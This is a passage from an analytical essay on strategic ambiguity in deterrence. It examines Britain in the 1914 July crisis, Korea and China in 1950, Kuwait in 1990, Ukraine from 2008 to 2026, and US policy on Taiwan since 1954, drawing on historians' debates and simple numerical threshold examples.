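On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in Sarajevo. On 5 July Count Hoyos, an aide to the Austrian foreign minister, arrived in Berlin with a letter asking what Germany would do if Austria moved against Serbia. The Austrians had reason to ask, because Germany had failed to back them in 1912 and 1913. This time the Kaiser told their ambassador that Austria could rely on Germany's full support even if it led to war with Russia. Bethmann confirmed this the next day, and both men urged Austria to act at once.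 Zagare (2009), in *After Sarajevo*, attributes this "blank cheque" to Bethmann's fear that Austria would otherwise leave the alliance or collapse.

Austrian planners took account of their own harvest and the French president's travels, but they hardly considered Britain. Zagare finds no detailed discussion of what Britain would do in a continental war.

Grey spoke to the German ambassador, Lichnowsky, on 6 July and to the Russian ambassador on 8 July. He said that he feared a wider war, offered to help calm the dispute, and asked Russia to reassure Germany that nobody was preparing to attack it. He made no threat, because he expected London and Berlin to manage the crisis together, as they had during the Balkan wars. His main source on German intentions was Lichnowsky, whose own government did not tell him its policy. Bethmann complained on 7 July that the English were duping Lichnowsky,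 and Berlin discounted the ambassador's reports about Britain.

Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. The next day the Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilise part of their forces if Austria attacked. Grey proposed that Britain, Germany, France and Italy mediate. The historian Jörn Leonhard, whom Mombauer cites, thinks Grey's eagerness to mediate encouraged the Germans to believe Britain would stay neutral. On 25 July Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in Grey's ministry, wrote that Germany might still hesitate if it came to fear that England would fight beside France and Russia.

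Austria declared war on 28 July and began shelling Belgrade the next day. The British Cabinet met on 29 July and, as its member John Burns put it, "decided not to decide". Only Grey and Winston Churchill favoured intervention. After the meeting the government told Lichnowsky not to count on British neutrality, and told France and Russia that Britain had no obligation to intervene.

Despite Snyder's worry about leaks, the difference between the two messages seems to have stayed secret long enough to matter. Mombauer writes that Berlin took the warning at face value, without knowing that the Cabinet was undecided or what Paris and St Petersburg had heard. Critics later accused Grey of duplicity. But the two messages, though they came after the first shots, had the combination an outside power in his position would want. The challenger expected intervention, and the protégé could not rely on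 it.

Bethmann, meanwhile, offered not to annex any part of France or Belgium if Britain stayed neutral. Grey rejected the offer on 30 July. The offer fits Werner's argument that attackers limit their aims to keep outsiders from intervening.

On the evening of 29 July Bethmann learned of Grey's warning. Bethmann then reversed course, according to Jack Levy, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable. He sent Vienna a series of telegrams urging it to stop after occupying Belgrade and negotiate from there, and at one point he threatened to abandon Austria. But Austria had already declared war, and with Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, urging it forward, it did not hold back.

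France advised Russia not to precipitate matters. In his diary on 30 July, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that France was sending this advice "on account of the ambiguous attitude of England".

Germany briefly regained hope of British neutrality on 1 August, when Grey appeared to offer that Britain, and possibly even France, would stay neutral. This was a misunderstanding, and the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who wrote a detailed study of the crisis, called Grey's part in the misunderstanding an inexplicable blunder.

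The Cabinet reached a firm decision only on 2 August. Two days later German troops entered Belgium, whose neutrality the European powers had guaranteed in an 1839 treaty, and Britain sent an ultimatum and went to war. Bethmann was surprised that Britain would fight over the treaty, which he called a scrap of paper. Otte argues that Britain also fought because most ministers had concluded that, whoever won, staying out would leave it weaker and with no say in the peace.

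### How the doubt affected each government

German leaders disagreed about what Britain would do. In March 1914 Bethmann thought that it would probably stay neutral at first and intervene if France were defeated. In May Moltke, who did not expect Britain to declare neutrality, complained that "our people" still did. In the roundtable, Levy suggested, though without certainty, that Bethmann and the Kaiser knew Britain would not let Germany crush France but counted on it entering the war too late to affect the opening offensive. Otte pointed to a conversation four days before Sarajevo in which Bethmann expected Britain to enter the war if Germany attacked France or Belgium.

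If Levy is right, the doubt was more about whether British intervention would matter than about whether it would happen. In the earlier example with a gain of 40 and a loss of 60, the challenger attacks only when the probability of intervention is below 0.4. If it expects to lose only 10 from a late or small intervention, it attacks at any probability below 0.8.

Fear of Russia also made Germany more willing to risk war. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 percent by 1917, and German leaders concluded that they could not be confident of winning a two-front war after that, so waiting looked dangerous too. In an invented example, a challenger that would lose 60 if the outsider intervened is deterred when the probability of intervention is above 0.4. If it expects to lose 20 by waiting, that threshold rises to 0.6. If it would lose only 10 from intervention, even certain intervention does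 not deter it, because waiting is worse. In the same way, a German government could expect Britain to fight and still take the risk.

The best evidence that doubt about Britain affected German risk-taking is Bethmann's change of course on 29 July. According to Levy, Bethmann had preferred a local war, and even a continental one, to peace because he assumed Britain would stand aside. Once he stopped believing this, he looked for a way out. But Russia ordered a partial mobilisation on the same day. Zagare (2009) argues in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* that Germany and Austria had both expected Russia to stand aside, and that the Germans then became much less confident that it would. It is hard to say how much each piece of news contributed to Bethmann's alarm.

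British vagueness had almost no effect on Austria, but Germany's promise of support, the "blank cheque", had a large one. William Mulligan told the roundtable that ministers in Vienna gave little thought to the wider European consequences of attacking Serbia. They may have assumed that German backing would keep Russia out, as it had in 1909. Zagare thinks that without the blank cheque Austria would have shown much more restraint, as it had in 1913, though he admits that it might have gone ahead alone.

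Germany wanted Austria to attack, and to do it quickly while Europe still sympathised over the assassination, so the blank cheque was not a simple case of moral hazard. Until 29 July Austria was mostly taking risks that Berlin had encouraged. But by making the promise, Germany lost control over what Austria did. Austria waited more than two weeks before it issued the ultimatum, and it ignored Bethmann when he changed his mind. A government that has said "we might help" can still step back fairly easily, whereas Bethmann had to threaten to break his word.

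Doubt about whether Britain would intervene made France more careful, as Poincaré's diary indicates, but how much more is uncertain. In November 1912 Poincaré had tightened the terms of the alliance with Russia, and during the crisis his ambassador in St Petersburg urged the Russians to stand firm and withheld vital information about Russian mobilisation from Paris. Otte thinks French advice to Russia was partly meant to keep Britain on their side. On this reading, the French were careful about how a war would begin but not necessarily willing to give anything up to avoid one.

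Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, expected Britain to stay out and pressed for mobilisation anyway. Russia already had French support and was determined not to let Austria and Germany have their way with Serbia. If Russia was prepared to run the risk without British help, Britain's vagueness about whether it would intervene was not restraining it. A British promise would also have added less to Russia's recklessness, which weakens the usual reason for withholding one.

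Zagare and Kilgour quote Crawford, who likewise saw no discernible British influence on Russia or Austria. The small British army would have made no difference on the eastern front in a short war, so neither government had much to gain or lose from British intervention. Grey's policy mainly influenced France and Germany, but Austria and Russia made the first military moves of the crisis.

### Why Germany was not deterred

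David Lloyd George, who sat in Grey's Cabinet, claimed in his memoirs that the outcome would have been different if Grey had told Germany in time at what point Britain would fight. Sazonov wrote much the same after the war. Neither was a neutral witness, since Lloyd George was building his own reputation and Sazonov had pressed for mobilisation. Albertini's criticism carries more weight because he also defended Grey on some points, including the refusal to promise neutrality in return for German respect for Belgium. But he concluded that Grey had never spoken plainly to Lichnowsky, and so had misled the German government up to the last moment.

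Mombauer rejects the idea that Berlin was misled. The Germans had heard clear statements of the British position in 1911 and 1912, and Lichnowsky passed on more warnings in July. The Kaiser's furious marginal notes on the telegrams suggest that by the end of July he no longer considered British neutrality a real possibility. German leaders hoped for neutrality because it would make the defeat of France almost certain, but in Mombauer's view their decisions did not depend on it. Some had long discounted what Britain could do. On a visit to England in 1911, the Kaiser asked what use it would be to land 50,000 men on a continent where armies numbered in the millions.

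Mombauer shows that a lack of information was not Berlin's main problem, but the argument is weaker on timing. Grey gave his most explicit warning during the crisis on 29 July, after Austria had declared war. Germany stayed on course afterwards, but it might have responded differently to the same warning three weeks earlier, before Vienna had committed itself. German policy as a whole did not change, as Mombauer says, but Bethmann did try to change it.

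Crawford thinks Grey's policy had a coherent logic, and he attributes its failure to the rivals' alliances rather than to its ambiguity. He argues that France could rely on Russia and Germany could rely on Austria, so neither depended enough on what Britain did. Zagare and Kilgour agree that the ambiguity was sound but reject his explanation of the failure. They argue that Austria added little to German strength in the west and that France was no match for Germany without Britain. They doubt that France would have behaved very differently without Russia, or Germany without Austria. To prove his point, they say, Crawford would need similar crises in which an ambiguous policy succeeded because the rivals lacked such allies.

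Grey's earlier crises come close to providing this comparison. In 1905 Russia was of little use to France because it had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but by 1914 it had recovered. Germany could also rely more on Austria in 1914 than it could over Morocco, because this time the quarrel was Austria's own. Both alliances were therefore worth more in 1914, when the straddle failed, than in the earlier crises, when it worked, as Crawford's explanation requires. The test is not clean, however, because Russia's recovery also made the Germans more afraid of waiting, which fits Zagare and Kilgour's explanation just as well.

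According to that explanation, no straddle could deter Germany once it had become determined, or readier to fight than to back down. The evidence offered is the Kaiser's boast in early July that this time he would not "chicken out", and Germany's refusal to yield to the British ultimatum on 4 August. The refusal is weak evidence about July, because by August German troops were in Belgium, and withdrawing would have humiliated Germany and forfeited its opening offensive. A government can become determined during a crisis as retreat becomes more damaging, and Bethmann's telegrams of 29–30 July suggest that he was still looking for a way to back down.

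Zagare and Kilgour's claim also requires Germany to have been very dissatisfied with its position, because a straddle can deter even a determined challenger if it finds war much worse than the status quo. Germany's fear of Russia suggests that it was this dissatisfied, but that makes the straddle itself a much less important cause. They concede that Germany may even have preferred a general war to the status quo, in which case no British policy could have deterred it, and they think we cannot tell from the evidence whether it did.

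German leaders probably gambled more because they feared waiting and expected little from the British army in the first months than because Britain was vague about its intentions. The vagueness still mattered for Bethmann, because it let him keep hoping for a war without Britain until it was very late to stop one.

### Could Grey have given a clear answer?

Grey was vague by choice before 1914, but in July 1914 he was vague partly because his government was undecided. Zagare and Kilgour quote Kagan's remark that "the British themselves did not know" what they would do. The failure in July is therefore weaker evidence against deliberate ambiguity than it first appears, since Grey could not simply have switched to a clear policy.

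The Cabinet would not have approved an early promise to fight for France, since only two ministers favoured intervention on 29 July. Lord Lansdowne, Grey's predecessor, believed that a perfectly explicit statement might have prevented the war, but he conceded that Grey was not in a position to make it. Otte (2015), in *The Long Shadow of War*, adds that a premature stand could have split the Liberal Party. A pledge that brought down the government would have been unlikely to deter Germany. Zagare and Kilgour argue that such a promise would not have been credible anyway, because the public favoured neutrality until Germany invaded Belgium.

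A private warning to Germany was a much smaller step than a public pledge to France, and Grey could perhaps have given it sooner. Haldane had delivered one in December 1912 without any such pledge, and Lichnowsky received another on 29 July, when most of the Cabinet still opposed war. Before the ultimatum to Serbia, the obstacle was largely Grey's own belief that Berlin would help restrain Austria. Keith Wilson, one of his sternest critics, says that this confidence let Grey ignore increasingly alarming reports from Vienna.

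Otte defends the delay, arguing that a direct threat would have ended cooperation with Berlin and might have driven Germany into the preventive war that Grey wanted to avoid. If Röhl is right about 1912, a threat had the opposite effect then. But in 1912 Germany could expect to be better prepared after a delay, with a larger army and a wider Kiel Canal, whereas in 1914 its leaders expected the balance to turn against them. A warning could probably have done most good early in July, when it might still have made Bethmann more careful about what he promised Austria. After 23 July it had much less chance of working.

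A promise to France, unlike a private warning to Germany, would have removed the reason Poincaré gave for urging Russia to be cautious. That loss might have been small, since his urging achieved little. Grey also saw that if he pressed Russia, the Russians would ask in return for a binding commitment, which he could not give.

The opposite course, an early declaration of neutrality, was closer to what most of the Cabinet wanted in late July, but ministers were not ready to announce it. Wilson notes that on 29 July they at least avoided having to publicly declare that Britain would not intervene under any circumstances. Grey would have opposed such a declaration, and the government might not have survived losing him over it.

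A British declaration of neutrality would probably not have kept the peace. On Levy's account, Bethmann was willing to accept a continental war if Britain stood aside, so a declaration would have given him what he needed. Sazonov already expected Britain to stay out, so Russia would not have lost any support it was counting on. France had the most to fear from neutrality. It might have pressed Russia harder to compromise, but it might equally have decided that its one remaining ally was too valuable to offend. Some German historians have argued more recently that British entry turned the war into a global disaster, but their argument is about how far the war spread, not whether neutrality would have prevented the fighting between Germany, Austria, France and Russia.

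Britain could also have taken a middle course and promised neutrality on condition that Germany left Belgium alone. Most of the Cabinet could have supported this red line. The historian J. Paul Harris, whom Zagare and Kilgour quote, thinks that Britain might in effect have abandoned the entente if the Germans had avoided Belgium. But Berlin would then have known that it could attack France by another route without fighting Britain. The German plan for a quick victory in the west ran through Belgium, so Bethmann would have had to persuade the generals to give up their main hope of winning. If he had succeeded, the red line would have protected Belgium but left France to fight without Britain.

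## Korea in 1950, Kuwait in 1990 and Ukraine since 2021: unclear, mixed and negative signals

Grey was deliberately vague before 1914, but the United States was unclear before the attacks on South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 mostly because it had not decided what it would do. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States said openly that it would not send troops. In each case, critics later argued that a firmer statement would have prevented the war.

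### Acheson's perimeter

On 12 January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the National Press Club in Washington which parts of the Pacific his country would defend. In *Crisis in Asia*, Acheson (1950) drew a line that included Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines. He said that nobody could guarantee other areas against attack, and that people there would have to resist first and then rely on the members of the United Nations. He left South Korea outside the line, and North Korea invaded it less than six months later. Within three days of the invasion, Senator Robert Taft was blaming Acheson and President Truman, and the charge that Acheson had given a "green light" has persisted.

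The speech was not a plain refusal to help, because Acheson also said that the United States had a more direct responsibility in Korea than further south, and that abandoning its aid programme there would be "utter madness". Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, explains that Acheson was trying to rescue a Korean aid bill that Congress had refused to pass. He may also have wanted to warn Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, not to attack the North.

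Rhee's government needed the warning, since in August 1949 the American general who advised its army reported that the South Koreans wanted to invade the North. He had told them that his advisers would leave and economic aid would stop if they did. Some officials in Seoul hoped to provoke an incident that would force American troops to stay. The historian Callum MacDonald, whom Matray quotes, therefore reads the speech as deliberate ambiguity, meant to restrain both Koreas. He may be right about the speech, but there is little sign that Washington had decided what it would do if the North attacked.

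### What Stalin and Kim expected

Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, needed Stalin's consent and Soviet weapons to invade the South. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) quotes the Soviet record of a March 1949 meeting at which Kim asked to attack and Stalin refused. Stalin said that the North's army was not clearly superior and that American troops were still in the South. He also said that an attack would break the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas, and that this would make American interference more likely.

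American forces left in June 1949. The prospect had at first alarmed Stalin, who thought Washington was withdrawing them to free Rhee to invade the North. When no invasion came, he considered letting Kim seize the Ongjin peninsula, a small area on the border, but in September he turned that down too. One draft of the decision contained a warning to Kim that the Americans would "certainly move their troops into South Korea". Another contained a prediction that they would take the matter to the United Nations, as they did nine months later. The troop withdrawal had removed one obstacle but had not convinced Moscow that the Americans would stay away.

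By 30 January 1950 Stalin had changed his mind enough to tell Kim he was ready to help, and in April they met in Moscow. A Soviet summary of the talks lists his reasons. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war without the Americans fighting to stop them, and China could now spare troops for Korea. The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb and a new alliance with China. "Information coming from the United States" also indicated that the mood there was against interfering.

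The Chinese revolution was an ambiguous signal of whether the Americans would defend South Korea. Grigory Tunkin, a Soviet diplomat in North Korea, had argued in September that after losing China they would do everything they could to save it. By April Stalin had concluded that the revolution made them less likely to intervene.

Kim was more confident. He promised to win in three days, before the Americans had time to prepare, and his foreign minister predicted that 200,000 party members would lead an uprising in the South. An attacker in this position cares about the probability that help will arrive before the defender loses, and can lower that probability by planning to win fast.

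Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. He told Kim not to expect Soviet troops and said the attack could go ahead only if Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, agreed. Mao first asked for Stalin's "personal clarifications", according to a telegram of 13 May from Roshchin (1950), the Soviet ambassador in Beijing. In June Stalin let the North Koreans use Soviet ships but barred Soviet personnel from taking part, in case their presence gave the Americans a pretext.

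These precautions shifted much of the possible loss onto Kim and Mao. In the earlier example with a gain of 40 and a loss of 60, an attack is worthwhile only if the probability of intervention is below 0.4. If others bear two-thirds of the loss, the attack's backer loses only 20, and the attack is worthwhile for him at any probability below two-thirds. Moral hazard therefore affected the attacking side too, because the man who approved the attack expected others to do the fighting.

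The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* describes a rival thesis that Stalin wanted the Americans to become entangled in a limited war in Asia. If so, no American warning would have deterred him. But he also told Kim to win before the Americans could "come to their senses", which is hard to reconcile with wanting them to intervene.

### How much the speech mattered

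Matray concludes that the speech had no perceptible effect on the decision. He found only one released Soviet document in which Communist leaders discuss it. On 17 January 1950 Vyacheslav Molotov, a senior Soviet leader, complained to Mao about Acheson's claim that Moscow was detaching parts of China, but neither man mentioned Korea. On the same day Kim pressed the Soviet ambassador in North Korea for permission to attack, but did not mention the speech. The North Koreans may have thought Acheson had put South Korea inside the line, because the *New York Times* had misreported him.

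However, a former Soviet official told the historians Sergei Goncharov, John Lewis and Xue Litai that Stalin had studied the speech carefully and that it had influenced him. The lack of documents is not conclusive, since no minutes of the April talks have surfaced. But Weathersby suggests that Stalin more likely learned about the American mood from NSC-48, a secret strategy paper that the Truman administration adopted in late December 1949 and that also left the Asian mainland outside the defence line. She thinks Stalin could have obtained it through a British spy, though she admits that this is an inference.

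If she is right, Acheson told Stalin nothing he did not already know. A bolder speech might not have helped, because Stalin could have compared it with the secret paper and concluded that Acheson was bluffing.

Blaming the speech also relies on hindsight. After a war starts, people look for a statement that might have encouraged it and forget similar statements that nobody acted on. Acheson pointed out that his line had also left out Australia and New Zealand, and no one invaded them. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Japan, had drawn the same line in March 1949, the month in which Stalin turned Kim down. American troops were still in South Korea then, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the line alone did not make an attack look safe.

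The Chinese revolution probably mattered most, because Stalin cited it as a reason and it provided him with Chinese reserves. The troop withdrawal made a quick victory possible. The speech mattered much less than either.

A credible American promise to defend South Korea would probably have prevented the attack, since Stalin asked at every stage whether the Americans would interfere. In the spring of 1950 Congress approved more aid for South Korea and senior officials visited Seoul, but these gestures fell well short of a pledge to fight. Washington could hardly have given one, because its strategy did not include defending South Korea. Truman decided to send troops only after the invasion, so American officials speaking honestly in January would have said, wrongly, that the United States would probably stay out.

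A firm promise might also have encouraged Rhee to attack. A promise to help only if the North attacked first would have been hard to apply, because both sides had been raiding across the parallel. Stalin approved of starting the war on the Ongjin peninsula because the fighting there would help to disguise who had begun it.

### China's warning in the autumn of 1950

By late September, UN forces under MacArthur had landed at Inchon and routed the North Korean army, and the Truman administration wanted to unify Korea by force. The United States was now the challenger, North Korea the protégé and China the outside power.

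China's premier, Zhou Enlai, gave his most direct warning at the start of October through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, because Washington had no reliable channel to Beijing. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) relayed to American embassies the warning that China would send troops to defend North Korea if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. This version specified both the trigger for intervention and its form. Zhou's own words may have been less definite. In the English summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he says China would "take charge of the issue".

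Most American officials did not believe the threat. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) traces their reasoning through the records of the time. The ambassador in Moscow called Zhou's warning a "ploy". Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", because he and Truman had tried to assure Beijing that they had no designs on China. The CIA believed China would act openly only with Soviet approval, and many officials distrusted Panikkar. Others thought China had missed its chance. According to a 29 September telegram to the State Department (1950), the logical time to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces were desperately defending a small corner of the peninsula.

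Ovodenko argues that Washington did not simply ignore the evidence. Between July and late August, papers for the National Security Council went from hardly mentioning Chinese intervention to calling it a "strong" possibility. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote on 3 October that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Korea in the same department, thought it was probably a bluff but still recommended sending only South Koreans north.

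Johnson's advice makes sense if the possible loss was large. With the same gain of 40 and loss of 60, someone who thought intervention possible but unlikely could reasonably go ahead. If the loss was 360, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and believing that the threat was probably a bluff would no longer be enough to justify going ahead. Washington underestimated how likely China was to fight, but its worse mistake may have been underestimating how damaging a war with China would be.

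Truman had authorised the crossing on 27 September, several days before Zhou spoke to Panikkar. China's earlier warnings had been less specific. China was also hiding its military preparations near the border, which helped it achieve surprise but made its threat less convincing. From mid-October some 80,000 Chinese troops crossed into Korea without MacArthur or Washington knowing, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*.

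An earlier public warning, with the troops in plain view, would have had a better chance of stopping the advance. It might still have failed, because American officials doubted that intervention was in China's interest, and a clearer message would not have removed that doubt. The exception for South Korean troops offered Washington a low-risk way to test the threat, though China might not have honored the exception if the South Koreans had approached its border.

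### Kuwait: an ambassador without a policy

According to Benson, critics of American policy in 1990 say that mixed signals helped make Iraq's invasion of Kuwait possible. Iraq had come out of its eight-year war with Iran deep in debt, some of it to Kuwait. Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, accused Kuwait of lowering the price of oil by pumping too much, and in July he massed troops on its border. Conquering Kuwait would remove a creditor and give him its oil and a longer coastline.

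On 25 July Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, at short notice. According to the transcript that Iraq later released, she told him that Washington had "no opinion" on conflicts between Arab states, such as his border disagreement with Kuwait. She also asked why he had moved troops to the border. On 24 July a State Department spokeswoman had said that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait but remained committed to its friends in the Gulf. On 31 July an assistant secretary of state, John Kelly, confirmed to Congress that there was no treaty. Iraq invaded two days later.

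Glaspie later told the *New York Times* that nobody had expected the Iraqis to take all of Kuwait. American officials had been thinking about a border dispute, which they did not want to fight over, and they did not make clear that they would see the conquest of the whole country differently.

Saddam does not seem to have treated the meeting as permission. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later called it routine and said that Iraq's leaders had never imagined that Washington would welcome an invasion. Aziz had reasons to deny having been fooled, but recordings of Saddam's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, support his general point. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied these records, found that Saddam had deeply distrusted the United States since learning in 1986 that it had secretly sold arms to Iran. It is hard to tell from this distrust, however, how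 likely he thought the United States was to go to war over Kuwait.

Saddam Hussein may have thought intervention quite possible and still expected to survive it, much as some German leaders discounted the British army before 1914. He told the US ambassador, April Glaspie, that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

President George H. W. Bush could have issued a clearer warning, but Arab governments were urging restraint while they tried to mediate. As with Korea, the United States had also not decided before the attack whether it would fight. Bush told reporters on the morning of the invasion that he was not contemplating intervention, and three days later he declared that the aggression would not stand.

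Later events provide a rough test of whether an explicit threat would have worked. By January 1991 the United States had about half a million troops in the region and the United Nations had set a deadline, but Saddam still did not withdraw from Kuwait. A warning in July 1990 might have done better, because giving up a conquest in public is harder than never attempting it. Most plausibly, it would have led him to take less, perhaps only the border oilfield and two islands he wanted, and left Washington to decide whether to go to war over them.

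### Ukraine: a promise without a date, then a refusal

In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but it set no date and offered no protection in the meantime. The declaration gave a government that wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO a reason to act before Ukraine joined, without making it more dangerous to do so. Russia fought a war with Georgia that August and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Scholars still dispute how much the declaration contributed to either.

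In late 2021 Russia massed troops around Ukraine again. On 8 December President Joe Biden said that the American duty to defend NATO allies did not extend to Ukraine, and that using force unilaterally was "not in the cards right now". He threatened severe economic sanctions instead. Vladimir Putin could therefore put the probability that American troops would intervene close to zero, and they did not intervene. He could be less sure how harsh the sanctions would be or how many weapons Ukraine would get. In January 2022 Biden added to that doubt by suggesting the allies might disagree about how to respond to a "minor incursion".

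CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in November to warn Putin about the consequences of an invasion. He told Congress the following March that Putin had expected a quick, easy victory and thought Russia's currency reserves would protect it from sanctions. On this account, Putin saw control over Ukraine as a very large gain and the loss as one he could manage.

The best argument for keeping quiet in December 2021 is that a war with the United States could have become nuclear, so even a small chance of one should have worried Putin. If he valued Ukraine at 180 and such a war at minus 1,000, a 16 percent chance of war would have been enough to deter him. But the war would have been a catastrophe for the Americans too, which gave him good reason to think they would stay out whatever Biden said. They had not fought for Ukraine in 2014 either. Silence might have raised his estimate of the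 chance that they would fight by a few percentage points, probably too little to change his decision.

Moral hazard does not explain Biden's statement. Ukraine was in no position to attack Russia, so a promise of help would probably not have made it reckless. The promise would have been hard to believe, and keeping it might have meant fighting a nuclear power.

A clearer signal about weapons and sanctions might have done more to deter Russia. Western governments eventually supplied far more help than they could have if Russia had won quickly, and if Putin had foreseen this, he might have decided the invasion was not worth it. But they could not have convincingly promised that help in 2021, because they had not yet decided to give it. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and governments sent the heavier weapons only after it had held out.

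### Ambiguity revived, and guarantees with conditions

On 26 February 2024, French President Emmanuel Macron said there was no consensus on sending Western ground troops to Ukraine but that nothing should be ruled out. He called this strategic ambiguity. Within a day, Germany, the United States and several other allies said they would not send any. A government acting alone can create doubt by refusing to say what it will do, but this is much harder for an alliance when other members state their own positions.

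Putin responded by warning that Western intervention risked nuclear war. In May Macron told *The Economist* that the question of intervention would legitimately arise if Russia broke through the front line and Ukraine asked for help, which made the possible trigger clearer. It is hard to say whether this restrained Russia, since Ukrainian resistance was a much more immediate obstacle to a breakthrough.

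In 2025 discussion turned to how to protect Ukraine after a ceasefire. Macron announced in September that 26 countries would contribute to a postwar force, on land, at sea or in the air. President Donald Trump had ruled out American ground troops but was open to providing air support. An American draft peace plan that leaked in November offered Ukraine a guarantee with conditions that seem designed to prevent moral hazard. Ukraine would lose the guarantee if it invaded Russia or fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg without cause. If Russia invaded again, the draft promised a "decisive coordinated military response" but did not specify whose forces would take part. It therefore defined the limits on Ukraine much more precisely than the American commitment.

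In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine on sending troops after a ceasefire. President Volodymyr Zelensky said later that month that a separate agreement with the United States was ready to sign. The British and French troops would commit their governments much as the American garrison in West Berlin committed the United States. Russia objected to any such force and said it would treat the soldiers as legitimate targets. Because the troops would arrive only after the fighting stopped, the plan also gave Russia a reason to delay a ceasefire.

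## The United States and Taiwan since 1954

The United States has kept part of its position on Taiwan vague for more than seventy years, a policy that began with a few small islands. When the Chinese Nationalists lost the civil war in 1949, their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, retreated to Taiwan. His troops also held Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups a few miles off the mainland, and some islands further north. Mao Zedong's government was the challenger because it wanted all of this territory. Chiang was the protégé, but he hoped to reconquer the mainland and kept attacking it, so the Americans had reason to restrain him too.

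In June 1950 President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to protect Taiwan and to discourage Chiang's Nationalists from attacking the mainland. In 1953 President Eisenhower stopped using the fleet to restrain the Nationalists. Communist guns began shelling Quemoy on 3 September 1954.

### Deterrence by uncertainty

In December 1954 the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The treaty could extend to other territories "by mutual agreement", so neither Mao nor Chiang could be sure whether the United States would defend Quemoy and Matsu. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called this "deterrence by uncertainty".

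Benson argues that the United States committed itself less firmly to the offshore islands than to Taiwan and the Pescadores because Chiang could have exploited a firmer promise. Both sides used the offshore islands in their skirmishes, and an outsider often could not tell who had started a fight. With a guarantee for Quemoy, Chiang could have provoked the Communists there and drawn the United States into a war on the mainland. He had much less opportunity to do that from Taiwan or the Pescadores, so a firm promise to defend them was safer.

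The Americans also told the two sides different things. In initially secret notes attached to the treaty, they reserved the right to decide whether to help Chiang. In public, Eisenhower and Dulles talked freely about using nuclear weapons against China. The political scientist William Newmann writes in *Deterrence and Commitment Across the Taiwan Strait* (War on the Rocks) that Chiang also had to agree not to attack the mainland without American approval, and that US officials eventually leaked this agreement to restrain him.

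Dulles doubted that the uncertainty could last. In a talking paper he drafted for the National Security Council in September 1954 (*Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*, Office of the Historian), he thought that doubt about the American response, along with bad weather, made an all-out attack on Quemoy unlikely for the moment. But the longer American aid and advisers kept going to the island, he wrote, the more this would create "an implied obligation", and the more prestige the United States would lose if it let the island fall.

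In January 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. Newmann describes the resolution as limited to those islands, whereas Defense One (2025) notes that it also covered "related positions" such as Quemoy and Matsu. The resolution did mention related positions, but it left Eisenhower to judge whether defending them was necessary, which was the loophole that Schelling complained about.

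The Communists captured one of the northern islands that month, and in February the US Navy helped the Nationalists abandon the Tachens, another northern group. Bevin Alexander recounts in *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* that Winston Churchill urged the Americans to give up the remaining offshore islands as well. They refused. In April China offered to negotiate, and the shelling died down.

### How Chiang used the vagueness

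By 1958 Chiang had moved about a third of his army to the offshore islands. American policy was to defend the islands only if the defence of Taiwan required it. Chiang's deployment made that much more likely, because losing the islands would now mean losing the troops. The vague commitment was meant to restrain him, but he had made it firmer without American consent.

The Communists fired about 40,000 shells at Quemoy on 23 August 1958 and blocked its supplies. Washington decided to escort Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of the island. It initially ordered its commander on Taiwan not to tell the Nationalists what it was planning, in case they took advantage. In a statement on 4 September, printed in the State Department pamphlet *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area* (1958), Dulles said that the United States was bound by treaty to help defend Taiwan and that Congress had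 authorised the president to use force. He also linked the security of Quemoy and Matsu to that of Taiwan but did not quite promise to fight for them.

Once the Nationalists expected American escorts, they cut back their own efforts to supply Quemoy. Some American officials suspected the Nationalists of trying to bring about a larger war. The convoys got through anyway, and in October the Communists suspended their fire. They later resumed it, but only on odd-numbered days. This routine lasted about two decades, according to *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis Revisited*. Chiang's government agreed to renounce force as its main means of recovering the mainland in return for a renewed American commitment.

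Neither crisis led to a war between the United States and China, and the Nationalists kept Quemoy and Matsu. Mao may never have intended to go further. *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises* (Hou, 2025) draws on the memoirs of Chinese commanders and concludes that he was extremely careful not to provoke the United States and never planned a large-scale war. If so, the Americans had no invasion to deter, and in 1958 Mao was largely testing how far they would go to defend Quemoy. He had a reason to test this because they had been vague about it.

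President Kennedy handled Chiang differently in 1962. Famine and upheaval on the mainland had persuaded Chiang that an invasion could bring down the Communists, and China moved an estimated half a million troops to the coast in response. Kennedy's officials told Beijing and Moscow that the United States would not support an attack, and Kennedy repeated at a press conference that its commitment was purely defensive. Newmann sees this as a model for today, in which the United States would clearly promise to defend Taiwan and set equally clear limits on what else it would support. But Kennedy had an easier task than Eisenhower, because nobody could have mistaken a Nationalist invasion for self-defence.

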